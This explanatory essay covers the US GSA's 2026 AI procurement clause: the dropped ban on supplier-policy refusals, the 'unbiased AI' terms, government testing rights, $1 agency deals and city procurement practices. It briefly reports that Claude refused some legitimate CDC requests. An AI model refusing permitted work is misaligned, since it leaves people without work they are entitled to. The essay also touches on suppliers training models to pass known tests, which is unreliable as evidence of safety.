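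In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy language models only if they followed "unbiased AI principles", which require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In its December 2025 guidance, OMB told agencies to revise their purchasing policies to match and to get documents from suppliers about their models (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

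GSA turned these policies into a contract clause and published the first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after the president banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from. Suppliers already on the Schedule would have 60 days to accept the change. A supplier that refused would risk its whole Schedule contract, according to the National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026).

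For a company that sells many other products through the Schedule, that threat could matter much more than its AI sales. A central clause also avoids the weakness of the energy-saving rules for computers, which relied on thousands of officials remembering to add a clause.

### The ban on refusals

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. These terms would have overridden the supplier's ordinary terms of service.

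The GSA's draft terms were meant to stop suppliers from restricting lawful government work, so that agencies could use a product they had bought for any of their tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). The Pentagon had made the same argument. The argument has some merit for civilian agencies too, because Claude had refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

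Lawyers who advise contractors thought the ban would remove useful safeguards. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* pointed out that the ban applied to the filters, usage restrictions and standing instructions that a supplier puts around a model. Suppliers often make a model refuse questions they know it can't answer reliably. For example, a supplier might block its chatbot from recommending drug doses because it gets too many wrong. Under the March draft, a health agency could have insisted on the answers, and the supplier might then have broken the draft's separate requirement that the system be truthful.

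The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, so refusals that came from training could have stayed. A supplier that wanted to keep a restriction would therefore have had a reason to train it into the model instead of using a filter. That might have changed how companies developed safeguards, though not necessarily for the better, since a filter is easier to inspect and correct. Training in a restriction would also have been risky after the D.C. Circuit ruled in September that such training can count as manipulation.

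The ban would probably have had little effect on the products sold to everyone else, because a supplier can loosen its filters for one customer, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

### How the clause changed

GSA gave suppliers two weeks to comment on the March draft. After complaints, it extended the deadline to 3 April, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. It published a second draft on 17 June and the final text on 28 September. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the first two versions, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the last two.

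| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | AI sold to agencies or used by contractors in their work for them | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, with some exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Lawful use and refusals | Any lawful government purpose; no refusals based on the supplier's policies | Only the purposes in the contract; ban on refusals removed | GSA does not appear to have restored either term |
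| Foreign components | Banned | Suppliers must use American-controlled models as much as possible; minor foreign components allowed if they pose no risk | Same general rule, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Intellectual property | Government owns its data and anything custom-made for it; supplier keeps its underlying model | Supplier also keeps its existing data and need not reveal trade secrets | Supplier also keeps general improvements that do not reveal government data |
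| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours of any confirmed or suspected incident | Notice within 72 hours, including incidents at other companies that handle government data | Notice within 72 hours if an incident affects the model and may affect government data |
| Government testing | At any time, using the government's own tests | Same right, but the government must explain itself if it penalises a supplier for bias | Right to test remains; government may suspend use at any time |

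In all three versions, GSA barred suppliers from using government data to train their models for other customers unless the government agreed.

Suppliers got much of what they wanted. By June, GSA had dropped both terms that echoed the Pentagon's demand. The PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the new protection for intellectual property. Suppliers' objections may not have been the only reason for the changes. On 26 March, while GSA was still taking comments, a federal court blocked the government's wider measures against Anthropic, which may have made GSA more cautious.

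The June draft drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Many concerned open models, which anyone can download. Nvidia argued that a developer who published a model could not be responsible for government data it never received. Palantir, which builds systems around other companies' models, argued that it could not be responsible for models it did not control. It also claimed that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule, and urged the agency to withdraw the clause.

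In September GSA accepted Nvidia's main point, and contractors now have to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA also exempted models from its rules on foreign control if their developers publish the code and training data, not just the weights. This gives developers a small reason to publish their training data, which outside researchers could use to study where a model's faults come from. But few developers are likely to give up valuable data for a contract exemption.

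### The dispute over "unbiased" AI

GSA tightened its requirement for unbiased AI, then relaxed it. In March suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, and in June they had to ensure that their models followed them. In September GSA required only "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty.

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, thought the changes showed that the original requirement was unworkable. Suppliers would have had to guarantee a result that nobody could clearly define or measure. They also faced a serious financial risk because OMB had made compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", a phrase that could expose a supplier to triple damages for a false claim, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*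 (2026).

The September version did not fully remove the problem, because the president's order still binds agencies. Agencies can request documents about how a supplier tests for bias and can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a supplier, though with less scope than before.

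A GSA spokesperson said the agency had tried to reduce duplicated work for suppliers, clarify their duties and make the clause more practical for commercial products. The spokesperson also called the process "highly collaborative" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### What has applied since October

The clause applies to GSA requests for bids issued on or after 19 October 2026 and to the resulting contracts. Officials may also add it to older contracts. It covers products such as chatbots, AI agents and writing tools with a built-in language model, if government data goes into or comes out of the model. It generally doesn't cover a contractor that uses AI only in its own back office.

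GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in an update on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another chance to comment. The clause doesn't apply to the Defense Department's own contracts, where Hegseth's order still requires suppliers to allow any lawful use. A company that sells to both civilian agencies and the Pentagon may therefore be able to keep a restriction in its civilian contracts that the Pentagon would reject.

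### Testing for safety, but no research

Most of the clause tells suppliers how to store, separate, protect and delete government data. Four terms come closer to AI safety:

- The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other qualities.
- The supplier must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.
- The supplier must give the government a way to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did.
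- The supplier must make reasonable efforts to design and train the model to be accurate and to admit uncertainty.

The right to test is potentially the most important contract term. As Hickok pointed out, OMB's guidance on unbiased AI lets vendors evaluate themselves, while GSA's clause lets an agency check a model directly. But the March draft set no pass mark for safety, and GSA does not appear to have added one since. An agency that wants to test a model has to choose or write its own tests and pay someone to run them. A supplier therefore doesn't know what score it needs, and may have no reason to do anything until an agency finds a fault.

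In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its tests secret. This makes it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass them, and NIST kept some of its TrojAI models secret for the same reason. But private customers learn nothing from the tests if the government keeps the results secret too. Publishing the scores but not the questions would let other buyers compare models, and could make a safer model more profitable. In 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board wanted GSA to grade cars in a similar way.

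The notice about weaker guardrails gives an agency time to test a model again or stop using it. The March draft required the supplier to describe the change, its purpose and how the supplier had evaluated the change. But the seven-day deadline starts when the supplier identifies the change, so an agency could be using the weaker model before it hears about it. The term also doesn't require the supplier to improve its guardrails.

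GSA avoided demanding research in its rule on oversight. In March, it wanted systems to summarise the steps between a question and an answer, including "decision points". The final version requires only a summary of the steps the system records, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A system can record that it searched a database and read three documents, but explaining how the model used them to reach its answer is still a research problem.

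GSA also seems to have dropped a term requiring suppliers to keep improving how they detect and reduce bias and other faults. That term came closer than any other in the March draft to requiring ongoing research. The remaining duty to make models accurate will probably change little, because developers already compete on accuracy for private customers.

The duty to report incidents applies only when government data is affected or at risk. A supplier would have to report that its AI agent had deleted an agency's files, but would not have to report discovering that the same model could help a member of the public make a weapon.

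### AI products for a dollar

In August 2025 GSA added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its Schedule, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. That month OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their products for a reported price of about $1 per agency for a year. The offers were part of OneGov, GSA's effort to negotiate single deals for the whole government.

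OpenAI and Anthropic plainly expected to gain something besides these payments, because running the models costs money and a supplier would have received only $1,000 if 1,000 agencies had accepted its offer. The budget argument leaves out this other gain when it implies that the government should have had no influence over the supplier.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100,000 federal employees use a product that costs the supplier $5 a month per person to run. The supplier spends $6 million a year and receives almost nothing. If it earns a 20% margin on ordinary sales, it needs $30 million of later sales to recover one year's cost. The $1 price therefore makes sense as an investment in future orders, in employees who learn to use the product, or in the reputation of having the government as a customer.

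The government can influence such a supplier if those future gains depend on meeting a condition. It has the most influence before it accepts the offer. Once employees have built their work around one model, switching is expensive, so the supplier can raise its price or resist new conditions.

A very low price also weakens penalties that depend on the size of the contract. Under the September clause, a supplier has to pay towards shutting down a system if the government ends the contract for cause, but GSA capped that payment at 25% of the order's value. On a $1 order, the cap would be 25 cents. The government could still stop using the product, but doing so might hurt the agency more than the supplier.

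Access to government users is valuable to AI companies. In 2026 GSA ended Anthropic's OneGov agreement, which had made Claude available to all three branches of government. Because each agency paid only $1, Anthropic lost hardly any revenue from the agreement itself, but it lost the chance to turn those users into paying customers.

GSA does not appear to have used the $1 offers to get better safety features. When it added the three companies to the Schedule, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs its purchasing service, said it wanted models that were truthful, accurate, transparent and free from ideological bias. He could have asked for safety tests then, while all three companies were keen to get their products into government offices.

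### How AI reaches city governments

Free and cheap AI causes a different problem for cities, because officials may be able to get it without a formal purchase. The best evidence comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in information technology or innovation departments. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates when they could get them.

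All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, and five could not develop their own. Cities therefore depend heavily on what suppliers offer, and conditions in their purchase contracts could cover most of the AI they use.

Cities' purchasing rules generally depend on price. Johnson and colleagues found that employees could acquire free or cheap AI without the checks that apply to larger purchases. Suppose a city requires competitive bids for anything above $50,000 a year. A department could buy 200 chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month each, for a total of $48,000 a year, and nobody would have to review how the chatbot handled residents' data or how often it made mistakes.

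Price is a poor guide to the harm an AI system can do. A free tool that helps officials decide who gets housing could affect people much more seriously than an expensive one that schedules road repairs. A city could solve this by reviewing AI systems based on how they are used, regardless of price, but it would need people to do the extra reviews.

Even a city that uses its formal process may not get the terms it wants. A lack of leverage over AI vendors was a common theme in the researchers' interviews. The researchers also found that vendors knew much more about their products than the cities did. A city that can't judge a safety claim is in a weak position to negotiate over it, and the researchers found that cities needed help to demand more from vendors.

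The study included only 19 employees, and the researchers found the cities through personal contacts. Ten of the employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. Small towns buy less and have fewer specialists, so the study may overstate the bargaining power of most local governments. It also did not include vendors, who might have explained which terms they would accept and why.

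### Pooling small budgets

Cities can increase their influence by asking for the same terms. The GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments that formed around the time of these interviews, publishes a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet in which vendors describe how their AI works. A city can use these documents instead of writing its own, and a vendor can prepare one set of answers for many customers.

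Vendors could be more willing to accept cities' terms if several cities asked for the same ones. Suppose a vendor would have to spend $30,000 on legal advice and testing to meet one city's terms. The city pays $50,000 a year for the product, and the vendor's margin is 20%. The vendor would earn only $10,000 in the first year, so it would probably refuse. If three cities asked for the same terms, it would earn $30,000 and break even. With ten cities, it would come out $70,000 ahead without any city increasing its budget.

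Pooling demand through standard terms works only if the cities all insist on those terms. If a vendor refuses them, each city is tempted to drop them to get a product its departments want. A vendor may also find enough customers among cities that never ask for the terms. Pooling helps less with costs that rise with each sale, such as paying a person to check every output.

There seems to be no public count of the suppliers that have accepted the coalition's terms. Johnson and colleagues note that there has been very little research on whether shared templates and guidelines help government employees in practice. Researchers could compare a vendor's contracts with member cities to its contracts with other cities. Even if members got better terms, that would not necessarily mean that the product or the research behind it had changed.

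Cities can also benefit from federal bargaining, because state and local governments can buy AI through GSA's Schedule. The March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA. Under that definition, a small city could get terms it could not have negotiated alone, though it would have no say in them.

### Stronger conditions and the risk of losing suppliers

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have both proposed stronger safety conditions for AI the government buys. GSA's clause already gives agencies the right to test a model and to stop using it. GSA could go further by setting a minimum test result or requiring an independent test before an agency signs a contract.

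The usual objection is that suppliers will stop selling to the government. In *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), the trade coalition CGP warned that GSA's March draft would leave fewer willing vendors, and that less competition would raise prices. Some companies that objected to the June draft said they might have to sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts. If they did, they would keep their government customers, but a condition that applied only to GSA contracts would lose much of its effect.

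The objection is strongest for small suppliers. If a condition costs $1 million a year to meet and a supplier earns a 20% margin, it needs $5 million of government sales to cover the cost. OpenAI might easily sell that much, but a small firm that has built one application on OpenAI's model probably would not. A rule meant to make AI safer could leave the government dependent on a few large companies, which would make any later threat to exclude one of them less credible.

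GSA can reduce this cost by testing the model once instead of testing every product that uses it. If 50 firms sell products based on the same model, a $1 million test costs $20,000 per firm. The September clause already lets contractors rely on existing certifications and statements from their subcontractors in some circumstances, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). A single test would miss safety problems that a firm introduces by connecting the model to the wrong tools or data, but the firm would only have to test what it had added.

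Carmakers stopped bidding for government orders in the 1960s, but mainly because the law kept the price too low. The dispute over GSA's clause gives little reason to think AI companies would leave over safety tests. Their main objections were to the terms on ownership, open models and responsibility for other companies' systems, and to the vague rule on bias. GSA gave way on many of these points but kept the government's right to test for safety in all three versions. Suppliers may have accepted this right because it requires little of them, and they would probably resist a test that a model could fail more strongly.
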